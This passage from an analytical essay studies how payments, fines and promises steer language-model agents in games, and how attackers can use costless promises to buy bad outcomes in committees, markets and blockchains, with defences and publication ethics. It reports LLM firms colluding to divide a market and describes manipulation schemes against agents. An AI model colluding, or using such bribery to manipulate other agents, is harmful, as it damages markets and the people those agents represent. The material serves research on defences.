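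Such trust is hard to test with payments that exist only in the prompt. *Artificial Effort* (2026), for example, offers models money for each correct answer but never pays them. An experiment on trust would need a payer that sometimes fails to pay what it promised and agents that can remember when it did.

### Fines in a repeated market

If the threat of fines is enough on its own, the fines should cost the agents nothing. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI* with pairs of language models running competing firms. In every round, each firm decided how much of each of two goods to produce. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, each specialising in one good. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs.

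One group of firms had no rules, another had a written ban on collusion, and a third faced warnings, fines and suspension. An automatic monitor checked the firms' output and market shares for signs of collusion. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Each condition had 90 runs.

| Condition | Average collusion, 0–4 scale | Runs with severe collusion |
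|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 6% |

The ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it. Penalties reduced collusion for all six pairings. But the firms also got a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing money from that of the feedback.

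The threat of fines was not enough on its own, and the monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines. The results don't include the total collected, but at the $200 minimum, fines would come to about $950 per run before any relief for good behaviour. Profits under the penalties averaged about $67,000 per run. The fines stayed in force throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the firms would have gone back to colluding without them.

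Penalties, like deposits, need to be larger when monitoring is less reliable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the condition for deterring a firm from colluding as $pS\ge\Delta\pi$, where $p$ is the chance that evidence leads to a penalty, $S$ is the expected loss from the penalty, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from collusion.

### Punishment by the agents themselves

In the standard public goods game, which *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) uses to study corruption, each of $n$ agents has $e$ tokens and can put some of them into a pool. The pool is multiplied by $r$ and divided equally. An agent gets back only $r/n$ of each token it contributes, so it gains $e(1-r/n)$ by keeping everything. The price of full contribution is therefore

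$$n\cdot e\left(1-\frac rn\right)=e(n-r).$$

With four agents, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, steering the agents toward cooperation costs 48 tokens, which equals their entire joint gain from contributing.

Punishment is cheaper. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models could join an institution in which an agent could spend one token to take three from another. In the example above, an agent gains 12 tokens by keeping everything, so another agent willing to spend slightly more than four could deter it. But each agent would rather leave that expense to the others. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), conventional language models in this experiment sustained contributions of 69–94%. The reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, sustained only 27–63%, and their explicit reasoning led them to free-ride.

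Language models may also punish the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares simulated players with people in a public goods game. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but slightly lowered the models' contributions. Models that contributed more were punished more, which removed the incentive to contribute.

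An outside payer could avoid both problems by funding the punishments and choosing the targets. *When Transparency Backfires* gives one agent, the leader, a limited budget for fines that resets each round. In theory, a small budget can be enough. If the leader in the four-agent example can impose only one fine of slightly more than 12 tokens per round, it can rank the other three agents and announce that it will fine the first one on the list that fails to contribute. The first agent then contributes regardless of what the others do. The second expects this and knows that it would be fined if it didn't contribute, so it contributes too, and the third does so for the same reason. The ranking method that secures a unique equilibrium with rewards therefore also works with a single fine, provided the agents can follow the reasoning.

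Rewards can also be designed for the worst case. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) considers language models that contribute one after another and calculates how large a reward must be for an agent to benefit from contributing more, even if the previous agents contributed the minimum.

Preventing cheating may work even better than punishing it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a court. Prevention also did better in the paper's own experiments, which used a more open-ended simulated society.

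### The size of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change how an agent plays, because it doesn't change how the actions compare. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used this idea to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), by Han, Huynh and colleagues, extended the test to five newer models, five languages and 10,000 games. In each game, two copies of a model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. The researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

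| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Defecting saved an agent 0.02 or 0.04 per round at the smallest scale and 2,000 or 4,000 at the largest, depending on what the other agent did. The price of mutual cooperation in a single round rose from 0.04 to 4,000, but the models did not become steadily less cooperative. Grok mostly defected at tiny scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. Cooperation changed most at the low end of the range, and it often rose for some models while falling for others.

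A payer could therefore change how often some models cooperate just by expressing the same payoffs in different units, and can't assume that an offer that works in dollars will work in cents. The experiment doesn't show how small a bonus can be and still change a model's choice, because it scaled the cost of cooperating along with everything else. A direct test would keep the rest of the game fixed and raise the payment for cooperating in small steps, past the point where cooperating becomes the dominant strategy.

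In *Exploit or conform?* (2026), scale mattered less than the balance between costs and benefits. The table gives cooperation rates for three models when the benefit of cooperating was $3. The prompt also included a level of "community belief" as a percentage.

| Cost of cooperating | Community belief | Qwen 3.8 | Gemma 4 | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| $4.50 | 50% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
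| $1.50 | 0% | 33% | 77% | 36% |
| $1.50 | 50% | 96% | 96% | 91% |

Multiplying the amounts by 1,000 usually made little difference, although it raised Muse's cooperation from 36% to 69% in one case. If the models treat a subsidy like a lower cost, a payment of $3 would move them from the first two rows to the last two. The statement about the community had almost no effect when cooperating cost more than its benefit, but it greatly increased the effect of the lower cost. A payer that can influence both the statement and the cost may need to spend less.

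### Payoffs compared with wording

Cobben and colleagues tested five ways to improve outcomes in their high-stakes stories, using six models and four wordings of each. Without any intervention, the models made the best choice for the group 62% of the time. A mediator's recommendation was the most effective intervention, raising this by 31 percentage points. It worked better than side payments and penalties, even though it changed nobody's payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, such advice should have no effect on an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

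The standard prompt in this experiment promised "significant compensation" that would make the recommended action more profitable than any alternative, but it gave no amount, so the study can't show how much a payer would have to spend. A model that took the promise literally should always have accepted it.

The same models could also respond to incentives in unwelcome ways. In Chicken, two agents head for a collision, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. When the prompts told each model that the other had signed a contract to swerve, the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 38%. With a non-binding message instead of a contract, the share was 26%. Going straight is the best response to an opponent that will swerve, but the models crash if both do it.

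Advice worked much better in these stories than the written ban did in the market experiment. The two tests differ in several ways, but one possible reason is that the firms had an explicit goal of making profits and many rounds to see that collusion was profitable. A payer that relies on wording alone will probably have less influence over agents that have clear goals and feedback.

An agent's role description can also override its payoffs. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios, using small open models (Qwen 7B and 32B, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B). In the 12 scenarios where the payoffs favoured pollution, agents with role descriptions almost never settled on the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see the full payoff table. Without the descriptions,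 the Qwen models reached it 65–90% of the time when they could see the payoffs, but Llama and Mistral still did not.

However, payoff tables did not always help the Qwen models find an equilibrium. In the 41 scenarios where the payoffs favoured environmental action, removing the role descriptions and showing the payoffs cut the larger Qwen model's success rate from 96% to 17%. A payer that made clean production more profitable might therefore get worse results if it also replaced the role descriptions with a table.

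A single sentence can affect cooperation more than the scale of the payoffs does, and not always in the expected direction. Han and colleagues told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When all the penalties were 1 or less, Qwen3 cooperated 91 percentage points more often if told it was selfish than if told it was cooperative. At larger scales, the difference was 68 points. The researchers could not explain this, but the game's story was a criminal interrogation, so the model may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police.

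### Do more capable models follow payoffs more closely?

How often models cooperate depends on how the game is presented. When Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their points, the newer ones defected with or without reasoning, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But in Cobben and colleagues' stories, standard measures of capability did not predict how often a model chose the best outcome for the group. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always cooperated when the prisoner's dilemmas were told as stories, but never when it was given only the payoffs. Evidently it could work out the incentives, but they affected its choices less in the stories.

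An agent can also seem to respond to payoffs when it does not. Given only numbers, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in that study, chose the equilibrium in almost every prisoner's dilemma. But it also failed every time in a game where one action was plainly best for both agents, though it had always succeeded when the same game came with a story. It was probably favouring a particular label or position instead of comparing the payoffs. Nearly all the larger models still solved that game without the story. A payer should therefore check, in the setting where the agent will work, that the agent changes its choice when the better-paid action changes.

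## How cheaply an attacker can use the same payments

A given outcome costs the same whether or not the payer means well. An attacker can make the same kinds of promises as a regulator, and sometimes its goal costs less to achieve. To compare the two, *Manipulation in Games* (Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues, 2007) defines two measures. Leverage is the improvement in the agents' total payoff that a payer causes, minus what it pays. Malicious leverage is the corresponding measure for harm.

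Let $U(z)$ be the agents' total payoff in the target outcome, $k(z)$ its price, and $X^*$ the set of outcomes in which every agent uses an action that is undominated without payments. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{LEV}(z)&=\max\Bigl\{0,\ U(z)-k(z)-\max_{x\in X^*}U(x)\Bigr\},\\
\text{MLEV}(z)&=\max\Bigl\{0,\ \min_{x\in X^*}U(x)-U(z)-2k(z)\Bigr\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Malicious leverage subtracts the payment twice because the attacker loses the money and the agents it wants to harm receive it. Both measures are conservative because, for a benign payer, they compare the target with the best outcome the agents might have reached without payments, and for a malicious payer, with the worst.

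In the paper's example, the police hold two members of Al Capone's gang, who each face up to four years in prison. A prisoner can stay silent, testify against the other, or confess, which convicts them both. Each prisoner's payoff is the number of years in prison they avoid.

| Own choice | Other stays silent | Other testifies | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Testify | 4 | 1 | 0 |
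| Confess | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Capone pays nothing, both prisoners testify and each avoids one year in prison. Suppose he promises each prisoner money worth one year if both stay silent, and money worth two years to a prisoner who stays silent while the other testifies. Staying silent is then each prisoner's dominant strategy. Together they avoid six years instead of two, and Capone pays them money worth two years in total. His leverage is the gain minus the payment, or $(6-2)-2=2$ years.

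The police chief can instead promise a prisoner who confesses a benefit worth two years if the other testifies, and five if the other stays silent. Confessing is then dominant, so both prisoners confess and serve the full four years, and the chief owes nothing. The years avoided fall from two to zero, which gives a malicious leverage of 2.

The measures include only the prisoners' payoffs, so the gang leader counts as the benign payer and the police count as the attacker. In the same sense, a regulator that broke up a cartel of pricing agents would have malicious leverage.

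In the prisoner's dilemma used above, malicious leverage is zero for every target, since no outcome has a lower total than mutual defection. In the stag hunt, both measures are zero for mutual Stag and mutual Hare because no action is dominated, so the agents might have reached any outcome without a payer. This assumption is too cautious if we know what they would have done. If they already play mutual Stag, an attacker that moves them to mutual Hare lowers their total from 8 to 6 and spends nothing.

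Blockchain researchers often use a ratio called the griefing factor, which is the harm to the victim divided by the harm the attacker accepts. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* (George, 2023) studies it mathematically. A designer can try to keep this ratio low without knowing why anyone would attack. But the ratio has no upper limit if the attacker never has to make the payments it promises.

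### Why mutual Hare needs a smaller promise

Any pure equilibrium has price zero, whether it is good or bad for the agents, but some can require larger promises than others. A regulator has to promise 3 to a lone Stag player to make Stag dominant, while an attacker has to promise only 1 to a lone Hare player to make Hare dominant, because that player already gets 3 and would get 4 by joining the other agent. (As before, these figures leave out the small extra amounts that break ties.) The attacker therefore needs a third of the regulator's reserve and pays a third as much if an agent makes a mistake.

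The attacker may need to promise even less if the agents are unsure of each other. An agent that assigns probability 0.8 to the other playing Stag expects 3.2 from Stag and 3 from Hare. Promising it just over 0.25 for playing Hare when the other plays Stag is enough to make it switch to Hare.

The attacker also has an advantage when the payers can't observe everything. The table lists how much each payer must pay out to make its target the only equilibrium.

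| What the payer can observe | Regulator, for mutual Stag | Attacker, for mutual Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents' actions | 0 | 0 |
| Only the action of the agent it pays | 3 | 1 |
| Only whether the hunt succeeds | Impossible | 1 |

In the second row, each payer pays one agent and the other agent follows. In the third row, the attacker promises one agent slightly more than 1 if the hunt fails, which makes Hare dominant for that agent. The regulator can't make Stag dominant with a payment based on whether the hunt succeeds, because if the other agent plays Hare, the hunt fails whatever the first agent does.

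The gap between what an attacker and a regulator must pay widens with more agents. If ten agents must all play Stag for the hunt to succeed, an attacker that sees only individual actions can pay one of them just over 1 to play Hare, and the other nine then do best by playing Hare too. A regulator with the same information has to spend 27 to rule out mutual Hare.

Redundancy reduces this advantage. If any five of the ten can hunt successfully, the attacker has to pay six agents, for a total of 6, while the regulator's cost falls to 12. But an attacker that can see everyone's actions can still prevent the hunt by promising slightly more than 1 to any Hare player when at least four others play Stag. All ten then play Hare, so the condition isn't met and the attacker owes nothing.

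### When a regulator and an attacker compete

Suppose the regulator promises 3.1 to a lone Stag player and the attacker promises 1.1 to a lone Hare player.

| Own action | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 3.1 |
| Hare | 4.1 | 3 |

Each agent now does best by doing the opposite of the other, so the only pure equilibria are the two mismatched pairs. The regulator pays 3.1 and the attacker pays 1.1, although each expected to pay nothing. In a third equilibrium, both agents randomise evenly, and both payers owe money half the time.

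In a mismatched pair, the agents get 3 from the game and 4.2 from the payers. The total of 7.2 is nearly as much as they would get from mutual Stag, so the main loser is the regulator. The attacker spends 1.1 to make the regulator lose 3.1, which gives a griefing factor (the victim's loss divided by the attacker's spending) of about 2.8.

The regulator can make Stag dominant again by also promising each agent 0.2 when both play it, which costs 0.4 per game. In general, if the attacker promises $b$ to a lone Hare player, mutual Stag costs the regulator $2(b-1)$. A promise of 2.1 raises this cost to 2.2, more than the 2 that the agents jointly gain from mutual Stag over mutual Hare. The attacker owes nothing in either case, because both agents play Stag if the regulator pays and both play Hare if it withdraws.

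The regulator can try to deter the attacker in the same way. If it promises $r$ to a lone Stag player, mutual Hare costs the attacker $2(r-3)$. But an attacker that only wants to cause damage can aim for a mismatched pair. At $r=4.1$, this still costs the attacker 1.1, and the regulator now loses 4.1. A regulator that expects opposition should therefore be careful about raising $r$ and keep the right to revise its offer after seeing the attacker's.

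The post *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* suggests that this kind of competition may protect some voting schemes. In *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008), two parties take turns bidding for votes with upfront payments or promises that depend on the result, and the winner depends on what both the parties and the voters want. But competition protects a scheme only if a defender knows about the attack and thinks it worthwhile to respond. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) notes that an attacker can no longer control a committee for free when a rival can also pay, but can still do so if entering the contest costs the rival even a little.

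### Four ways to buy a bad outcome

In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours own a green area and vote on whether to sell it to a developer. Suppose each would lose 100 from the sale. The developer offers each neighbour 0.01 for voting yes, plus 100 if that vote is decisive.

1. If the other two both vote yes or both vote no, a neighbour can't change the result and might as well collect the 0.01.
2. If the other two disagree, a yes vote causes the sale, but the developer makes up the loss and adds 0.01.
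3. Voting yes is therefore strictly dominant. All three do it, none of the votes is decisive, and the developer pays 0.03 in total.

The neighbours lose 300. A single owner would have refused any offer below 100. The same promises work on a committee of any size under any majority rule short of unanimity. The promises cost almost nothing because three yes votes were already an equilibrium, since no neighbour could have stopped the sale alone.

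A dominant firm can exploit its customers in a similar way. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley modelled this in 1991, and Segal and Whinston improved the analysis in 2000. Suppose three buyers would each save 10 if a rival entered the market, but the rival needs at least two of them as customers. The dominant firm offers contracts that forbid buying from anyone else. A buyer that expects the other two to sign loses nothing by signing too, so all three may sign for almost no payment.

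If the buyers are more likely to refuse together, the incumbent can divide and conquer by paying two of them 10 each. The third then signs for free because it can't attract the rival alone. The incumbent pays 20 and the buyers forgo savings of 30. The incumbent gains only if keeping the rival out is worth more than 20 to it. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) maintain in *Naked Exclusion* that such contracts are normally too expensive to be profitable, except under special conditions such as a minimum firm size in the industry.

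The best-known case on blockchains is the "P + epsilon" argument, which Buterin (2015) credits to Andrew Miller in *The P + epsilon Attack*. Some systems use votes to determine facts about the outside world, and reward every user who votes with the majority. Suppose the reward is 10, and an attacker promises to pay 11 to anyone who votes for the false answer if the true answer wins.

| Own vote | Majority votes for the truth | Majority votes for the falsehood |
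|---|---|---|
| True answer | 10 | 0 |
| False answer | 11 | 10 |

Each voter now does best by voting for the falsehood, whatever the others do, so the falsehood wins and the attacker pays nothing. The voters don't have to believe the attack will work, because the attacker covers their losses if it fails. With 1,001 voters, at most 500 can be on the losing side, so the attacker needs 5,500 in reserve.

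The fourth case concerns the miners who keep a blockchain's records. An attacker who bribes miners with more than half of the mining power can rewrite recent transactions, but the currency may then collapse, and the miners would lose their future income. Budish (2018) estimated the cost of such an attack by assuming that the attacker would have to cover this whole loss. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, showed that the attacker can pay much less, because each miner needs compensation only for the loss that its own participation causes.

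Suppose a successful attack would cost the miners 10,000 in total, and each miner believes that taking part changes the chance of success in proportion to its size. With ten equal miners, each would lose 1,000 and change the chance by 10%, so each must be paid 100, for a total of 1,000. With a hundred, each would lose 100 and change the chance by 1%, so each must be paid only 1, for a total of 100. Both totals leave out the income that miners give up during the attack. When power is spread among many small participants, which is meant to make a system harder to capture, each one ignores most of the damage it does.

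### What has happened outside the models

These arguments show what rational agents would do if they believed the promises. There is much less evidence from actual events. Newman notes that majority attacks have hit several cryptocurrencies, with varying results, but attackers can also buy or rent mining power, so these cases don't show that bribery works. Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin-style mining has the same theoretical weakness as the voting systems but had survived, perhaps because enough participants cared about something other than profit. Newman is less confident in their goodwill, because miners did not leave one large group in great numbers after it manipulated timestamps for profit.

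Dal Bó cites American data in which interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. Free control of committees could help explain this ratio, but so could other things, such as benefits the groups would have received anyway. Election history offers some support for the theory. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) wrote in 1881 that bribery had been rampant when voting was open and had probably declined under the secret ballot.

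The theory of exclusive contracts does not fit the three cases that most shaped American law on the subject, but it does better in the laboratory. In an experiment also called *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier found that buyers resisted more successfully when they could talk to one another and the seller had to make them all the same offer. When the seller could offer them different terms, it excluded the rival more often, and it used divide and conquer more if the buyers could talk.

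A promised payment that never comes due leaves nothing to trace, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none occurred. Such promises might also work on AI agents. Contracts helped GPT-5.2 reach mutual Stag in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, so a promise to pay a player who alone chooses Hare might lead the same model to mutual Hare.

### Hiding actions from the attacker

A free promise works only if the payer can see the agents' actions and the agents trust the payer. A defender can try to hide the actions from an attacker or keep the agents from trusting the attacker, but most such defences also affect benign payers.

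Secrecy makes bribery much more expensive for Dal Bó's developer. If the developer sees only whether the neighbours approved the sale, it can't reward decisive votes separately, so it has to compensate two neighbours in full and pay 200 instead of 0.03. But secrecy also prevents the public from holding individual voters responsible. Suppose each committee member also loses 20 if the public catches it voting for a bad proposal. Under open voting, the developer only has to cover this loss for all three members, which costs 60. Under secret voting, the public would replace all three after a bad decision, so the developer has to pay two of them 120 each, or 240 in total. If the penalty were 300 instead of 20, the bribes would cost 800 under either system. Open voting would then be preferable, because the public could remove only the members who took bribes.

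In the stag hunt, secrecy does more harm to the regulator, because it can no longer use its free promise and may be unable to secure mutual Stag at all. Secrecy therefore makes most sense where the agents already behave well and don't need steering.

A better arrangement for AI agents would be records that the regulator can read and outsiders can't. The regulator would still pay nothing in the stag hunt, while an attacker that saw only the result would have to pay 1. This works only if the agents also can't prove to the attacker what they did. On blockchains they often can, because a digital signature may be enough to prove that a participant broke the rules (Soóki-Tóth and Seres, 2025).

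### Making promises harder to believe

If agents think an attacker's promise has only a one-in-ten chance of being kept, the attacker has to promise a lone Hare player 10 instead of 1. That exceeds the 3 that a fully trusted regulator needs, so a large enough difference in trust can cancel the attacker's advantage. A regulator can publish its accounts and let agents sue it for unpaid promises, but an anonymous attacker can't easily do either.

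Automated contracts can remove this difference. Soóki-Tóth and Seres study blockchains on which a program exchanges the bribe for proof of the misbehaviour, so neither side has to trust the other. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit credibly "dual-use", since it supports cooperation but also makes threats and extortion more effective. They suggest limiting where AI agents can make binding commitments and which kinds they can make, and keeping people involved where the stakes are high. Such limits also make it harder for a benign payer to offer agents an automatic guarantee.

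Another proposal is to give agents unique identifiers, which would let them build up reputations. An extortionist could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but would have to take the losses from doing so and then escape punishment. Identifiers may therefore help honest payers more than extortionists, though with some loss of privacy.

### Deposits

Deposits can help a regulator and hinder an attacker. If each agent in the stag hunt forfeits a deposit of 1 for playing Hare, Hare yields 2 instead of 3. The regulator then has to promise a lone Stag player only 2 instead of 3, while the attacker has to promise a lone Hare player 2 instead of 1. Deposits require someone who has the power to collect them and knows which action should forfeit them, and an attacker with that power could penalise Stag instead.

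In Buterin's voting example, deposits increase the amount an attacker must be able to pay. If voters in the minority can lose a large deposit, the attacker has to promise more than that deposit to make the false answer dominant. The attacker still pays nothing if the attack works, so the defence relies on nobody having a large enough reserve.

Whether a deposit is needed to keep honesty an equilibrium depends on what the attacker pays for. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, compare two kinds of bribe on blockchains where participants' influence depends on how many tokens they own. If the attacker pays only when the attack succeeds, honest behaviour remains an equilibrium, but everyone taking the bribe is also an equilibrium. If the attacker pays for misbehaviour whatever the result, honest behaviour is no longer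 an equilibrium, though penalties can restore it.

But penalties don't always eliminate the bad equilibrium. If a successful attack destroys 90% of a token's value, a participant that forfeits 100 tokens loses only what 10 were worth before. The more damage the attack does, the less the attacker has to pay to keep participants cooperating with it. Holding deposits in a different currency would avoid this problem. Deposits also tie up honest participants' money. Giving newly issued tokens only to those who behave well avoids this, but it reduces the value of what ordinary users hold.

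### Agreements and voting rules

Agents can also defend themselves with binding contracts. The three neighbours could sign one that makes anyone who votes yes pay the others. This would raise the developer's cost as high as they liked, provided they had enough money to make the penalties credible and a court to enforce them. Talk alone wouldn't be enough, because voting yes would still be the dominant strategy for each of them. Binding contracts can also hinder benign steering, since agents that can make them can collude to collect a regulator's promised payments.

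Changing the voting rules requires no money. Suppose the neighbours can hear the developer's offers and then vote secretly on whether the sale should require unanimity. Dal Bó proves that the developer can no longer get the sale approved for free. If the rule change itself needs all three votes, the developer has to pay one neighbour 100 to block it. If any single neighbour can impose unanimity, the developer has to pay all three, 300 in total, and can no longer gain from a sale that does more harm than good. But unanimity lets any neighbour veto a proposal, even one that would benefit the group.

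Louis-Sidois and Musolff, in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, likewise find that a committee costs more to bribe when decisions require a larger majority, particularly if its members are diverse. Bribery costs less when the committee is larger, or when members vote openly or one after another.

How many agents should have to agree depends on what an attacker would want. Requiring unanimity protects a group against harmful changes, but it makes a ten-agent stag hunt easy to sabotage, because the attacker has to pay only one agent to defect. A system that needs protection from both harmful changes and sabotage could require many agents to approve an unusual action, but only some of them to keep a useful service running.

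### Detection and law

You can't tell from the result of a vote whether someone bought it. The Ethereum Foundation's *Subjectivity Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) points out that, without outside information, a protocol can't distinguish a vote in which 80% are honest and 20% are lying from one in which the proportions are reversed. Karakostas and colleagues add that bribery is hard to identify in practice, especially when the money moves outside the blockchain.

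A defender has a better chance of detecting the offer, because a promise only works if it reaches the agents. But the attacker can approach them privately, because an agent with a dominant action doesn't need to know what the others were offered. A defender could reward agents for reporting such offers, but it would have to check the reports, or agents would invent offers to collect the reward. Hammond and colleagues recommend tamper-evident records and monitoring for suspicious patterns across networks of agents. They also warn that monitoring can intrude on the privacy of the people the agents represent.

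Legal penalties can deter an attack that costs nothing to carry out, if they are large enough to make up for a low chance of being caught. Budish argues that law also scales better than payments. Courts and police have a largely fixed cost and can protect much more economic activity at little extra cost, while a system that relies on payments alone has to spend more on security as the value at stake grows.

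Newman notes that law is weaker against attackers who are anonymous or in other jurisdictions. Law also has to distinguish bribes from legitimate subsidies, even though the two can involve identical promises. A ban on paying other people's agents would stop much benign steering. Licensing approved payers would allow it with some delay, but would give attackers a reason to target those payers.

### Whether to publish these methods

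The main argument for publishing an attack is that defenders need to know about it before they build a system. Buterin described the P + epsilon attack and several possible defences in the same post. Dal Bó's analysis of bribery also shows when secret ballots help and when they don't. Withholding the basic theory would achieve little now, since the zero-price theorem, the committee example and the blockchain argument have been public for more than a decade.

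The argument against is that attackers can use a new result immediately, while defenders may need years to change a system already in use. A method for finding the cheapest promise also reduces the skill an attack requires, particularly if AI agents can apply it. And some results are of little use to defenders. A general theorem about small participants helps designers choose a better structure, but a cost estimate for a particular network mostly helps an attacker judge whether it can afford to proceed.

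To address the problem, Hammond and colleagues favour encouraging research that helps beneficial uses more than harmful ones, though they acknowledge that the two can't be separated completely. They want early studies of the risks and benefits of giving agents the power to commit themselves, along with tests of how groups of agents behave when some are hostile. They also call for companies and AI safety institutes to share information about security weaknesses and coordinate their response to incidents.

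By that standard, there is a good case for publishing general results and defences, including results about who should be able to see agents' actions and how many agents a system should depend on. The case is weaker for publishing a worked-out attack on a system in use. Researchers could tell the system's operators first and give them time to fix it before publishing the details, as is common in computer security. That is harder when no single operator can make the change, as is often true of blockchains and could become true of networks of AI agents with many owners.
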